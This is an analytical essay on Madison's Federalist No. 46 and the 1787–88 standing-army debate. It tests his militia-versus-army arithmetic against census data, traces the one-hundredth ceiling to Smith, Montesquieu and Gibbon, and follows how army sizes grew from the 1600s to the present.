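# The Federalist argument that state militias would outnumber any federal army

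## The quarrel over a standing army, 1787–1788

In *Federalist, no. 46*, published on 29 January 1788, James Madison, a Virginian who had helped write the proposed Constitution of the United States, argued that the new federal government could not use an army to crush the states. He estimated that such an army would have at most twenty-five or thirty thousand men, and that nearly half a million armed citizens under their own officers would oppose it. The essay was part of a wider quarrel over whether a free country could safely keep professional soldiers in peacetime, which most of its readers already knew well.

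The quarrel took place during ratification, the process by which the states accepted or rejected the Constitution. Since 1781 the thirteen states had lived under the Articles of Confederation, which gave Congress no power to tax and could not be amended without the consent of every state legislature. Half a dozen amendments had already failed because of that rule. The convention that met in Philadelphia in May 1787 therefore wrote a different rule for the Constitution, as the Center for the Study of the American Constitution explains in *Ratification of the U.S. Constitution* (2021). Nine states would be enough to put the new government into operation among themselves, and a specially elected convention in each state, not the legislature, would decide. Supporters and opponents both accepted that a state convention had to adopt or reject the text as a whole.

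Supporters of the Constitution called themselves Federalists, and their opponents became known as Anti-Federalists. The labels can mislead, since the Federalists wanted a stronger national government and many Anti-Federalists saw themselves as defending a federation of states. The contest was close in some states. In Virginia, where Madison faced Patrick Henry and George Mason, the convention argued for nearly a month and then ratified by 89 votes to 79, according to Lumen Learning. By then the Constitution already had the nine states it needed, the last of which ratified on 21 June 1788.

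*The Federalist* was campaign writing for this contest. Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and Madison wrote its eighty-five essays under the shared name "Publius", and the first appeared in a New York newspaper on 27 October 1787. They addressed the freemen of New York, who were to elect their own convention, and printers in other states soon copied the essays, as the Center for the Study of the American Constitution records. The Library of Congress, in its guide *The Federalist Papers*, quotes a letter in which Madison told Thomas Jefferson that the writers were not "mutually answerable" for each other's ideas, because they seldom had time to read one another's pieces before the printer wanted them. This matters here because Hamilton wrote most directly about the army clause, while Madison compared the numbers of militia and federal troops.

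### Why Americans feared professional soldiers

A standing army is a force of professional soldiers, called regulars, that a government keeps even in peacetime. The alternative was the militia, the able-bodied free men whom a state could call to arms. Most served part-time, and most supplied their own weapons.

English hostility to standing armies went back to the civil war of the 1640s. Parliament raised an army that defeated Charles I, but it lost control of the army, and Oliver Cromwell's soldiers drove out the Parliament they had fought for. Bovée (2018), in *Standing Armies*, traces how John Trenchard and other Whig writers, who distrusted royal power, drew a general rule from this episode that an army would destroy any constitution that failed to break it. Many American colonists read *Cato's Letters*, which Trenchard wrote with Thomas Gordon.

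A generation after Cromwell, the danger came from the crown. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 26* (1787) that Charles II kept 5,000 regulars in peacetime and that his brother James II kept 30,000, whom he paid from his own civil list without asking Parliament for the money. When the revolution of 1688 removed James, Parliament named the army among its charges against him (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *Eng. Bill of Rights*, 2024). The Bill of Rights of 1689 then made a peacetime army unlawful "unless it be with consent of parliament" (The Founders' Constitution, *Bill of Rights, sec. 6*). It set no limit on size, so Parliament could keep as many regulars as it was willing to pay for. Hamilton relied heavily on this point, arguing that the English, at the height of their zeal for liberty, had thought legislative control a sufficient safeguard.

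Colonists applied the same rule to Parliament itself. After the war with France ended in 1763, Britain decided to keep about 10,000 troops in America. According to Bovée, colonists who considered themselves Englishmen believed that this alone violated the Bill of Rights. The National Park Service explains that soldiers occupied Boston from 1768, after violence between townspeople and royal customs officers over the new taxes. World History Encyclopedia's *Boston Massacre* puts the first contingent at roughly 2,000. On 5 March 1770 a group of these soldiers killed five residents. Every year from 1771 to 1783, a patriot leader gave an address on or near the anniversary. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Commemorating the 250th Anniversary of the Boston Massacre*, most of the speakers talked less about the shooting than about the general evil of keeping mercenary armies in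 free cities. The Declaration of Independence included standing armies among its grievances against the king.

Victory did not settle the matter, partly because the Americans' own army had given them some cause for worry. *Defending a New Nation, 1783–1811* (Maass, 2013) describes how officers camped near Newburgh, New York, who had gone years without pay, called a meeting in March 1783 to consider threatening Congress with force. George Washington talked them out of it. That June several hundred unpaid soldiers surrounded the state house in Philadelphia, and the delegates moved to Princeton. A New York opponent of the Constitution who wrote as Brutus dwelt on Newburgh in *Brutus 10*, published five days before Madison's essay. He argued that if a Caesar or a Cromwell had commanded in Washington's place, his readers might have had their constitution "at the point of a bayonet".

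In 1786 indebted Massachusetts farmers, many of them veterans, broke up court sittings and began to threaten the national arsenal at Springfield in what became Shays' Rebellion. The state could not rely on many of the militia companies it called up, because they sympathised with the rebels. Congress asked six states for 1,340 soldiers, but local volunteers beat off an attack on the arsenal before any of those troops arrived. Many political leaders concluded that the country needed some regular troops. But the episode also gives some support to Madison's argument, which depends on militiamen siding with their neighbours against a government.

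### The army and the militia of 1788

The federal army was tiny. In June 1784 Congress disbanded the rest of the wartime force except for eighty men guarding stores, and the next day it called for 700 men to serve for one year. It asked for another 700 in 1785, on three-year enlistments, and renewed that figure in October 1787. A 1789 document in the Papers of the War Department, *A statement of the Troops in the service of the United States*, lists the establishment under the October 1787 acts as one regiment of infantry and one battalion of artillery.

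The army's actual strength is a little less certain. Maass gives 672 men in service out of 840 authorised when the new government began, plus artillery detachments at Springfield and West Point. MacGregor, in *The Formative Years, 1783-1812*, gives about 800 officers and men for August 1789. Nearly all of them garrisoned forts along the Ohio River, where they were too few to deal effectively with the British posts, the Indian nations or the white squatters they had orders to remove. Washington had asked for 2,630 regulars in 1783, but Congress turned down a plan much like his, chiefly because of the cost. Madison's hypothetical army was roughly forty times as large as the real one.

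Each state decided who belonged to its militia. The clearest general description comes from the federal militia act of May 1792, which called for the enrolment of "every able-bodied white male citizen" between 18 and 45. MacGregor judges that the act did little more than give federal recognition to the organisation the colonies had long had, so it is a reasonable guide to 1788, though state rules varied. Enslaved people and most free Black men did not belong to the militia. The "citizens with arms in their hands" of Madison's essay were therefore mostly white men of military age.

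Each militiaman had to provide his own weapon and equipment. The states grouped the men into companies and regiments and were responsible for training them and appointing their officers. Madison describes these officers as men drawn from the ranks, with ties to both the militia and the state governments. A militia officer in 1788 therefore owed his commission to his state, unlike a regular officer in the pay of Congress.

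### What the Constitution proposed

Under the Articles, Congress needed the assent of nine states to raise troops, and it depended on the states for both men and money. The Constitution removed both obstacles by letting Congress "raise and support Armies" directly, in peace as well as in war, and levy the taxes to pay for them. It also made the president commander in chief. The main restraint on the army was that Congress could not appropriate money for it for more than two years at a time.

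The proposed Constitution divided power over the militia between Congress and the states. Congress could call out the militia to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. It could also provide for organising, arming and disciplining the militia, and would govern any part of it in federal service. "Discipline" here meant mainly the system of drill. The states would appoint the officers and train the men, but had to follow the system Congress prescribed. Some Anti-Federalists complained that this left the states with little more than the choice of officers.

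The Anti-Federalists argued that, since both sides agreed standing armies were dangerous, the Constitution should not grant an unlimited power to raise one. In *Brutus 10*, Brutus conceded that the country needed guards for its arsenals and small garrisons on the frontier. He proposed a clause that would allow only those troops in peacetime, unless a foreign power threatened an attack, and would require the assent of two thirds of both houses of Congress to raise any peacetime troops. He warned that rulers might use an army to support a seizure of power, or that the army might overturn the government that had raised it and impose whatever form its leader liked. Two weeks earlier, *Brutus 8* had reprinted a speech by the British politician William Pulteney on how either could happen. Pulteney said that soldiers lived under different laws from everybody else and that their only principle was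 obedience to their commander. The decency of the present officers was therefore no protection, he argued, because a government could replace them in a moment.

Hamilton replied first that the states had hardly been stricter. In *Federalist* No. 24, which the University of Louisville reprints with a commentary, he counted only two state constitutions, those of Pennsylvania and North Carolina, with a clause against peacetime armies, and even these said only that such armies "ought not" to exist. Four other states allowed them with the legislature's consent. His larger argument, in No. 26, was that an army big enough to threaten the country's liberty would have to grow by stages over several years. Congress would have to vote on it in public every two years, while the opposition party would have every reason to object loudly and the state legislatures would be watching. A plot to build such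 an army would have to continue through successive elections without any member revealing it.

Hamilton also answered the obvious objection that a president who already had a large enough army could pay for it without asking Congress. He replied that no pretext would let a president collect such a force in peacetime. If a war or rebellion made one necessary, he argued, that was a calamity with "neither preventative nor cure", though an unlikely one for a united country. This concedes a good deal, because war is when governments build large armies, and the two-year rule is weakest once the soldiers are already in the field.

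Madison's essay begins at about this point. He too thought the plot absurd, and said so at some length, but he then supposed that the federal government had a regular army as large as the country could support, entirely devoted to it. His answer relied on the states, which would organise and lead the militia. Bovée argues that Madison respected the states' traditional role as a check on armies while Hamilton ignored it. That contrast seems too sharp, because in No. 26 Hamilton expected the state legislatures to be the voice of the people's discontent and, "if necessary the arm" of it. He did not, however, estimate whether the states would be strong enough to resist.

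When Federalists defended the need for regulars, they insisted that part-time soldiers could not face professionals, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the militia could defeat a federal army. The Louisville commentary summarises Publius as holding that only a professional army can defeat a professional army. Madison told the Virginia convention in June 1788 that disciplined veterans attacking the country would certainly succeed if they met only irregular, undisciplined militia. Five months earlier, in No. 46, he had doubted that regulars could ever conquer the militia. Both claims can be true if the militia in No. 46 is much larger, better led and more united than the one that would meet an invader. The argument of No. 46 then depends on those advantages, and each is open to question.

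Madison's argument also assumes that an army is made of people, so a country's population limits the army's size. Nobody in 1788 had reason to doubt this. An automated force is a military or police force in which machines do most of the work that soldiers did, with few or no human operators. Its size depends on how many machines a government can obtain, supply and keep running, and hardly at all on how many people will enlist. How strong was Madison's comparison of numbers against the regulars of his own day, and how strong is it against an automated force?

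## Madison's argument and its arithmetic

Madison compares the size of the state militias with that of a federal army only near the end of *Federalist* No. 46. Most of the essay is about whether the people would give more support to the federal government or to the states. He expects the states to have the advantage and to win most disputes without fighting. In the military passage, he replies to readers who still feared that a future Congress might build an army and then overrule the states.

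### Remedies short of war

Madison treated both governments as agents of the same people, so the outcome of any quarrel between them would depend on which side the people took. He thought they would naturally favour the states, which would fill more offices, manage more of the business that affected people at home, and employ more of their friends and relations. He pointed out that during the Revolutionary War, when Congress was directing the defence of everything the public cared about, people went back to preferring their own state governments after the first enthusiasm. Members of Congress would depend on the same voters, and he expected them to bring local loyalties with them.

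If Congress still overstepped, the next remedy was refusal to cooperate. In an unwilling state, citizens could decline to help federal officers carry out a measure, the governor could show disapproval, and the legislature could create legal obstacles. Madison thought this would cause real difficulty in any state and serious difficulty in a large one, and that the federal government would hardly want to face several neighbouring states acting together.

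David Kopel, a constitutional lawyer at the Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank, judges in *Federalist No. 46* (2010) that state non-cooperation worked for a long time, in good causes and bad. He cites state resistance to the Fugitive Slave Act and, a century later, to school desegregation. He thinks the balance shifted after 1936, when the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Butler* that Congress could spend money for purposes outside its listed powers, and states came to depend on federal grants. On his account, formal resistance to desegregation ended when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education money to segregated schools, and the few occasions when presidents sent troops mattered less. If he is right, the federal government could overcome non-cooperation without an army, which Madison did not foresee.

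An attack on the rights of all the states at once would bring a stronger response. Madison expected the state governments to write to one another, agree on a plan and, if Congress did not back down, fight as the colonies had fought Britain. He doubted that any federal government would be mad enough to provoke this. Britain had been the larger part of an empire attacking the smaller, whereas Congress would be one set of representatives opposing thirteen others, with all their shared voters on the states' side.

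His opponents could still answer that Congress might build up the army in advance. Madison replied that this would require voters to elect an unbroken succession of traitors, who would have to keep to one plan for years while the states and the people watched the army grow and continued to "supply the materials". Like Hamilton in No. 26, Madison was counting on a build-up taking time. If Congress started with the 700 men of 1787 and doubled the army at every two-year vote, it would need six votes, or about ten years, to exceed 25,000 men, though a war would shorten that considerably.

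### What Madison grants, and the five premises

Madison then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the federal government has an army "fully equal to the resources of the country" and entirely devoted to that government. Granting the army's loyalty concedes more than granting its size, because he could have argued that American soldiers would refuse to fire on their neighbours. He does not use that argument in this passage, so his reasoning has to hold even against an army that obeys every order.

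The rest of the passage comes down to five premises:

1. The ceiling premise: no country can keep more than one hundredth of its people under arms, which in the United States would mean at most 25,000 to 30,000 men.
2. The militia premise: nearly half a million armed citizens would face that army.
3. The organisation premise: state governments, and officers chosen from among the militiamen, would unite and direct those citizens.
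4. The allegiance premise: the people would side with their states against federal usurpation.
5. The numbers premise: so small an army could not conquer so large a militia fighting for its own liberty.

Madison concludes from these premises that the states, with the people on their side, could "repel the danger". The ceiling and militia premises give the ratio of militiamen to soldiers. The organisation and allegiance premises let him treat half a million scattered men as one force, and without them the ratio means little. The numbers premise lets him use the ratio to predict the outcome of a war.

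Madison supports some of his five premises better than others. He attributes the ceiling on the army's size only to "the best computation", without saying whose, and gives no source for the half million militiamen. He bases the organisation and allegiance premises on points made earlier in the essay and on the way the colonies had combined against Britain. His evidence for the numbers premise is the Revolution, and he remarks that the people who knew that war best would be the readiest to deny that regulars could conquer such a militia.

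Madison writes only that "it may well be doubted" whether regulars in that proportion could ever conquer the militia. He does not predict that the militia would win a pitched battle, keep the army out of the cities or finish the war quickly. His argument doesn't require this, because the states only have to avoid being subdued. A few lines later he makes a much bolder claim, that the peoples of Europe would speedily overturn every tyranny on the continent if they had weapons, local governments of their own choosing, and officers attached to both those governments and the militia. The Revolution is poor evidence for that, because it ended British rule in thirteen colonies but did not overthrow George III.

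Madison closes with a dilemma that he calls "altogether conclusive". Either the federal government will depend sufficiently on the people, in which case that dependence will restrain it, or it will not, in which case it will lack their confidence and the states will easily defeat it. The second half does not follow, because a government can escape the control of voters and still be popular with many of them, for example if it has won a war or oppresses only a minority. The militia might then split, and his sums depend heavily on its staying united.

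### The sums

Madison puts the largest possible army at one hundredth of "the whole number of souls", or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. He is therefore assuming that a quarter of the people could fight. An army of 25,000 implies a population of 2.5 million and 625,000 able men, and an army of 30,000 implies a population of 3 million and 750,000 able men.

Madison's half million militiamen are therefore only two thirds to four fifths of the men his fractions allow. He does not explain the difference, but he may have left out older men and those the states excused from service. The army takes one able man in 25, so if all the others had opposed it, each soldier would have faced 24 men. That ratio stays the same as the country grows, because the army and the militia grow together. With half a million militiamen, the ratio falls to between 17 and 20 to one.

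Madison's population figure was too low. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census Historical Facts* gives 3,929,214 people for 1790, two and a half years after the essay, and the country had not grown by a third in that time. In *Federalist* No. 55 Publius put the population at about three million, either then or by the first census, but he counted each enslaved person as three fifths of a person. Counted that way, the 1790 total is still more than 3.6 million. The state-by-state returns in *Chapter 2.0. U.S. Population*, which omit the territory that became Tennessee, include 694,280 enslaved people and 807,094 free white males of sixteen or over, whom the census counted separately to gauge the country's industrial and military strength.

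| | Madison, lower figure | Madison, higher figure | Returns of 1790 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 2,500,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,893,635 |
| Army at one hundredth | 25,000 | 30,000 | 38,936 |
| Men able to bear arms | 625,000 | 750,000 | 807,094 (free white males of 16 and over) |
| Militiamen per soldier, if the militia is half a million | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Men per soldier, if every other able man opposes the army | 24 | 24 | 20 |

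The real population would thus have allowed an army about 30 per cent larger than Madison's higher figure. Enslaved people account for much of the change in the ratio, because they raise the limit on the army's size but add nobody to the militia. Free white males of sixteen or over were a quarter of the free population, as his fractions require, but only about a fifth of the whole population. Their share of the whole was a quarter in Massachusetts and one in seven in South Carolina, where 43 per cent of the people were enslaved. Many of these men were also too old to fight. Still, the corrected ratio of 13 to one gives the militia a very large advantage in numbers.

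Madison's comparison of half a million militiamen with 30,000 regulars would be weakened more if a quarter of the militia joined the federal side than if the army were twice as large. The militia would outnumber an army of 60,000 by about eight to one. If a quarter of the militiamen stayed at home, the rest would still outnumber 30,000 regulars by between twelve and thirteen to one. But if that quarter joined the federal side, 375,000 men would face 155,000, a ratio of about 2.4 to one. The two sides would be equal if 235,000 militiamen, a little under half, changed sides. Madison gives no figure for how many might do so.

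### Hamilton's versions of the argument

Hamilton argued for the states' power to resist in *The Federalist 28* (1787), a month before Madison's essay, but gave no figures. He held that if representatives betray their constituents, the people keep an "original right of self-defence" that stands above any form of government. If the rulers of a single state turned tyrant, he argued, its districts would have no governments of their own, so citizens would have to take up arms without a plan, and the rulers could crush them early. In a federation, the people could use one government against the other. He expected state legislatures to detect a plot sooner than the public would. They could then organise opposition through the civil officers they already controlled and join forces with other states.

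Hamilton also considered distance, which Madison's ratio leaves out. He argued that if a federal army put down one state, distant states would be preparing fresh forces. To fight them, the army would have to leave the first state, where resistance would start again. On this reasoning, the army's total size matters less than how much territory it can hold at one time. He agreed with Madison that a country's resources limit its army, and he thought any growth in those resources would strengthen the people in proportion.

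Hamilton leaves a difficulty unresolved in No. 28. In the first half of the essay, he defends the federal government's right to use force against insurrection and warns that militia might not be enough to put down a rising that spread through a whole state. In the second half, he praises resistance led by whole states. The same events could fit either description, depending on whether Congress or the state was in the right. Each side would be sure that it was, and a federal government bent on usurpation would certainly call its opponents insurgents.

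Hamilton, in *The Federalist 29* (1788), published twenty days before No. 46, relied more on the militia's quality than on its numbers. He thought it futile to train the whole militia, because competence takes more than a day or a week of practice and the lost labour would cost nearly as much each year as the civil governments of all the states. The most one could ask of the people at large, he thought, was that they be properly armed and assemble once or twice a year to show it. He wanted a "select corps of moderate extent", well trained and ready to take the field. He argued that no army could threaten liberty while there was a large body of citizens "little if at all inferior to them in discipline".

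Some Anti-Federalists feared that a select militia of this kind would be a standing army under another name. Hamilton answered that its members would be the sons, brothers and neighbours of everyone else, and that the states would appoint their officers. He did not explain how a corps of moderate extent could also be a large body of citizens. If he was right that most militiamen would never train seriously, that is also a problem for No. 46, because most of Madison's half million would have weapons but little skill, and would have to make up for that with their numbers and their cause.

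### What the passage licenses

The Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, ties the people's right to keep and bear arms to the need for a well-regulated militia. Some Americans who want few limits on gun ownership read No. 46 as evidence that the amendment exists so that citizens can fight a tyrannical government. Carl Bogus, a law professor, calls this kind of view insurrectionism. He argues that the Americans who broke with England were not fundamentally suspicious of government. That describes Madison in No. 46 fairly well, since he ridicules the fear of federal tyranny even while answering it, but it is hard to reconcile with Brutus.

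Kopel defends a strong right to own guns and reads No. 46 as showing that an armed population is the ultimate safeguard of freedom. But he denies that the essay allows any individual to decide that the government has become tyrannical and resort to violence. On his reading, the states would lead any resistance, and private arms and state governments together protected Americans. In *Federalist 46 and the Second Amendment* (2018), the constitutional scholar Michael Dorf also takes the passage to refer to organised state militias. He was criticising *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to keep a gun for self-defence. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion cited No. 46 to show that "militia" once meant the whole body of able-bodied men. Dorf objects that Madison was writing about insurrection led by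 states, which has little to do with defending a home against burglars.

Dorf then takes the founding sources literally. If the amendment was meant to keep the states able to resist federal tyranny, he argues, it should protect weapons useful for that, including machine guns, which Scalia thought governments could ban. Dorf welcomes the ban but objects that the Court presented a modern compromise as the original meaning.

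The two men therefore agree on who would lead, and the text supports them. Madison gives his militia officers "chosen from among themselves" and state governments to unite and conduct it. He treats private arms and the existence of state governments as separate advantages. When he imagines Europeans with weapons alone, he says only that it is "not certain" they would fail to throw off their rulers. He becomes confident once he adds local governments and officers. The "not certain" remark is the best support in No. 46 for the view that private arms are enough, but it is weak support.

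Kopel goes too far in saying that Madison relied on the entire American population possessing firearms, since half a million men were between a fifth and a sixth of the population by Madison's own figures. Dorf also goes too far in saying that the people would defeat the tyrant on battlefields, because Madison wrote more cautiously about conquest. Scalia and Dorf are each partly right about the meaning of "militia". Madison cannot have meant a small organised corps, because half a million was most of the able-bodied men in his estimate, but he imagined these men serving in units that the states had formed.

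In the military passage, Madison predicts who would win a war between the federal government and the states acting together, but he does not say there who has a legal right to start one. Hamilton says the people have a right of self-defence, but he writes that citizens who rise without a government to organise them have little beyond "their courage and despair". Neither man wrote these essays to advise private armed bands, and neither explained what citizens should do if their own state government joined the usurpers.

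In October 2020, six people faced charges of conspiring to kidnap Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer and overthrow the state government. A gun-rights columnist responded in Bearing Arms' *The Second Amendment, Tyranny, And Federalist 46* (2020), which discussed what the founders thought about resisting tyranny. Madison's essay is a poor precedent for the alleged plot because he expected elected state governments to call out and direct the militia, and the six were accused of trying to overthrow such a government.

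## The limit on how large an army can grow

Madison took the size of his hypothetical army from "the best computation", which well-known European writers had been repeating for half a century. They presented it as a limit on what a state could afford, claiming that a government that kept more than a hundredth of its people as soldiers would ruin the country. None of them showed how anyone had arrived at the fraction.

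### Where the hundredth came from

The French political philosopher Montesquieu wrote in his 1734 *Considerations* on the greatness and decline of the Romans that constant experience in Europe had shown that a prince with a million subjects could not maintain more than ten thousand troops without ruining himself. He thought soldiers in the ancient republics could easily have been one in eight of the people, and he explained the difference by land ownership. Citizens with roughly equal farms could support themselves on campaign and had something to defend. When a few rich men acquired most of the land, it supported slaves and craftsmen instead of soldiers, and the state had to raise taxes to pay its troops.

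In 1776, two famous books repeated the estimate that a state could keep at most a hundredth of its people under arms. The Scottish economist Adam Smith, in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, reported it as a common computation about the civilised nations of modern Europe. The historian Edward Gibbon, in the first volume of his *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, credited it to "the ablest politicians" and wrote that a state keeping more than that "in arms and idleness" would soon exhaust itself. Sententiae Antiquae's *The Necessary Tools of Despotism* reprints Gibbon's passage.

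Madison's version is stricter than those of Montesquieu, Smith and Gibbon, who all said that a state could not go further without ruin or exhaustion. Madison made one hundredth of the population the largest standing army any country could have, as if no government would ever accept ruin. But a government trying to seize absolute power might well accept it for a year or two, which could be long enough to succeed.

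It is uncertain whether Madison followed Gibbon, Montesquieu or Adam Smith. In January 1783 he helped draw up a list of books for Congress, which *The Library List of 1783* (Loren Eugene Smith, 1969) attributes to "James Madison, and others". The list, reproduced as *Reading recommended to the Continental Congress*, includes Gibbon's history, Montesquieu's works and *The Wealth of Nations*, so he very probably knew all three.

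Adam Smith seems the most likely source. He estimated that men of military age were a fourth or a fifth of the people, and Madison's two fractions imply a quarter. Montesquieu also gives a quarter, though, as the share of adult citizens in an early Roman census. There is a little more evidence in *Federalist* No. 10, where Madison argued that a large republic with many competing interests would be safer from any one of them. According to the online magazine The Federalist (2019), the philosopher Samuel Fleischacker sees this as an extension of Smith's argument that many religious sects keep one another in check, which appears in the same long chapter as Smith's remark about soldiers. All of this evidence is circumstantial. If Madison did use the chapter, he ignored its main military conclusion, that a militia must always be much inferior to a well-disciplined standing army.

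### Why a farming country could spare so few

Smith explained the limit by asking who supports a soldier while he is away. A hunter or a herdsman feeds himself on campaign much as he does at home. A farmer can go to war between seed-time and harvest without losing much, because the crop grows without him and the old men, women and children can do the rest. But a carpenter, smith or weaver loses his whole income when he leaves his workshop. Wars had also become too long for farmers to be home for the harvest. The public therefore had to pay its soldiers all year, and it could keep only as many as the remaining workers could support in addition to themselves and the civil government.

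A rough calculation shows why the limit is low. Suppose half the people work, and each worker produces enough to support 2.1 people at the ordinary standard of living. A hundred people then produce enough for 105. If the civil government uses two of the extra five, three are left for the army. When a worker becomes a soldier, the country loses his output of 2.1 but no longer has to support him as a civilian, which saves 1. His food, pay, weapons and transport might take twice what it takes to support an ordinary person, which adds 2. Each soldier therefore uses 3.1 (2.1 plus 2, minus 1), so a hundred people can support just under one soldier.

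These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how sensitive the limit is to output. If each worker produced a fifth more and everyone else lived no better than before, the same hundred people could support nearly seven soldiers. An army lives on what is left after everyone else has eaten, and in a poor farming country a small improvement in output can multiply that surplus. HistoryNet describes such an improvement from the eighteenth century onwards. More boys survived to become healthy young men, stronger work animals and better machines reduced the need for human labor, and many of the men farms no longer needed moved to the towns, where armies could recruit them.

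A government also has to collect the surplus. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, a study of army sizes since 1600, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) point out that a state needs officials who can assess and gather taxes before it can use its country's wealth. They also cite the economist Henry Sidgwick's argument that conscription is a tax in kind. Paying market wages to a very large army would require ruinous taxes, whereas conscripting men at low pay makes the conscripts bear much of the cost. The Congress of 1787 could not levy taxes and had voted for 700 men, far fewer than the American economy could support.

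Transport also limited the size of armies. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but somebody had to bring their food and ammunition, and most armies took food from the surrounding country. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Onorato and his co-authors argue that before the railway, an army of millions would have quickly starved, however many men a government could recruit.

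### Gibbon's opposite conclusion

Gibbon used the limit of one soldier per hundred people to explain how soldiers came to rule an empire. He wrote that no strength, weapon or skill could let one man keep a hundred others in constant subjection, and that a petty tyrant with a hundred armed men could not hold down a district of ten thousand people. But a disciplined army of 100,000 could rule a country of ten million as it pleased, even though the ratio of soldiers to people was the same.

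Gibbon's reason was that discipline has little effect in a very small force, and a very large one is too unwieldy to act together. An army of the right size moves as one body. Gibbon does not explain the rest, but presumably ten million subjects scattered across a country cannot combine as fast as the army can march. He thought that even ten or fifteen thousand guards could terrify the largest crowd that ever filled the streets of a capital. Madison's army would have been two or three times that size, in a country whose largest city, New York, had about 33,000 people in 1790.

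Madison never mentions Gibbon's argument, but his essay contains an answer to it. Gibbon was describing subjects with nobody to organise them, while the Americans already had thirteen state governments and a body of militia officers. Both men thought unity mattered more than numbers. Madison expected both the citizens and the army to be united, so his answer depends on the citizens being organised.

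Gibbon's main example, the Praetorian Guard, is harder for Madison to answer. The emperor Augustus formed the Guard, gave its members double pay and privileges, and stationed only three of its cohorts in Rome to avoid alarming the people. After fifty years Tiberius gathered all of them into a fortified camp overlooking the city. Gibbon puts their number at scarcely fifteen thousand, and calls their violence the first symptom and cause of the empire's decline. They never had to conquer the provinces, because they could threaten the senate in Rome. Madison asked whether an army could subdue the whole American people, but a few thousand men who captured the president and Congress might not need to, at least at first, if the rest of the country kept obeying orders from the capital.

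### How far armies outgrew the limit

Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and divided the size of each country's forces by its population. They concentrated on years of war, left out reserves and domestic police, and where they could, counted the men actually serving instead of the official authorised strength. Great powers at war had on average 1.8 per cent of their people under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth, 1.7 per cent in the nineteenth and 3.4 per cent in the twentieth.

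By these figures, the assumed ceiling was already too low for wartime in Madison's century. It may still have been a fair rule for peacetime, when governments kept smaller armies. Foreign soldiers also inflate some of the early shares. Sweden reached 19 per cent in 1632, but historians estimate that more than four fifths of the men under Swedish command in several battles of that war came from elsewhere. Hiring foreign mercenaries does not take farm workers from the hiring country, so a ruler with enough money could avoid part of Smith's limit.

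Revolutionary France declared a *levée en masse*, a general call to arms, in August 1793, and many writers date the mass army from then. The French army reached 732,474 men in 1794, or 2.7 per cent of the population. That was twice as many men as at the previous peak in 1747, but the population had also grown, so the share rose by only about 60 per cent. The share fell to 1.7 per cent in 1795 and 1.4 per cent in 1797. Napoleon returned to an older kind of conscription, in which a wealthy man could pay for a substitute, and his army also peaked at 2.7 per cent, in 1812. The journal version of the study, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), finds little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point in levels of mobilisation. In *Cliometric Approaches to War*, a review of economic research on war, Eloranta and Hoffman say the Revolutionary and Napoleonic conflicts changed the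 nature of warfare. Both judgements could be right, because soldiers who believe in a cause may fight differently even when a country does not have many more of them.

Both sides in the American Civil War raised larger armies relative to their populations. In 1865 the Union army had about a million men on its rolls, between 4 and 5 per cent of the people in the loyal states. The Confederacy had about 465,000 on its rolls at the end of 1863, though many of them were absent. That was about 5 per cent of the nine million people counted in the seceding states in the 1860 census, and more than 8 per cent of those who were free. About three and a half million enslaved people did much of the work that allowed so many white men to leave home.

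By 1945 the United States had about twelve million people in its armed forces, out of a population of about 140 million. It now has about 1.3 million on active duty, out of about 340 million. The table uses Madison's assumption that a quarter of the people can fight to show how many able people there would be outside the forces for each person in them.

| | People in the forces | Share of population | Able people outside the forces, per soldier |
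|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's limit | 25,000 to 30,000 | 1% | 24 |
| France, 1747 | 364,000 | about 1.7% | 14 |
| France, 1794 | 732,000 | 2.7% | 8 |
| Confederacy, end of 1863 | about 465,000 | about 5% | 4 |
| Union, 1865 | about 1 million | about 4.5% | between 4 and 5 |
| France, 1918 | about 5.3 million | about 16% | about one half |
| United States, 1945 | about 12 million | almost 9% | just under 2 |
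| United States today | about 1.3 million | about 0.4% | more than 60 |

The last column is only a rough guide. For example, women served in 1945 and serve today, and modern societies have a different mix of ages. But it shows how much Madison's reassurance depended on the limit on an army's size. If an army can take in 9 per cent of the population, the citizens' advantage in numbers almost disappears, and at 16 per cent the army outnumbers everybody else who could fight.

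Onorato and his colleagues attribute most of the growth to the railway. They tested this by comparing armies before and after 1789 (the French Revolution), 1859 (the first major use of railways in a war) and 1970 (the arrival of effective cruise missiles), allowing for lasting differences between countries. They found no clear change after 1789. After 1859 the great powers' wartime armies were about two million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970 the share was two points lower. When they added the length of each country's railways to the analysis, each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and the 1859 date no longer explained much of the growth.

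One objection is that governments expecting a war may have built railways because they wanted large armies. Against this, the study cites earlier research showing that threatened governments tended to nationalise their railways, and that countries which did so then built less track than those where the lines stayed private. It also compares Britain's army with its navy, which did not depend on trains to reach the enemy. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of soldiers grew by 1,231 per cent and the number of sailors by a little over 150 per cent. Trench warfare on the continent must explain some of that gap, but the railway result also holds, somewhat more weakly, when the two world wars are left out.

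The evidence that missiles led to smaller armies is much weaker. The link disappears when the world wars are excluded, and the great powers have fought few wars since 1970 from which to judge. Nuclear weapons arrived in the same period, and France, as the study notes, never faced a war after 1945 that required a mass army. The idea is still plausible, because a government that can hit distant targets accurately has less reason to send a million men to the front.

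### What citizens gained from mass armies

By Madison's arithmetic, the world wars should have been the most dangerous time for self-government in the countries that fought them, but some of those countries extended the vote, taxed the rich more heavily and spent more on welfare. One explanation is that a government that needs millions of citizens to fight has to offer them something in return, and that it can't easily use soldiers who were recently civilians, and expect to be civilians again, to oppress their own families.

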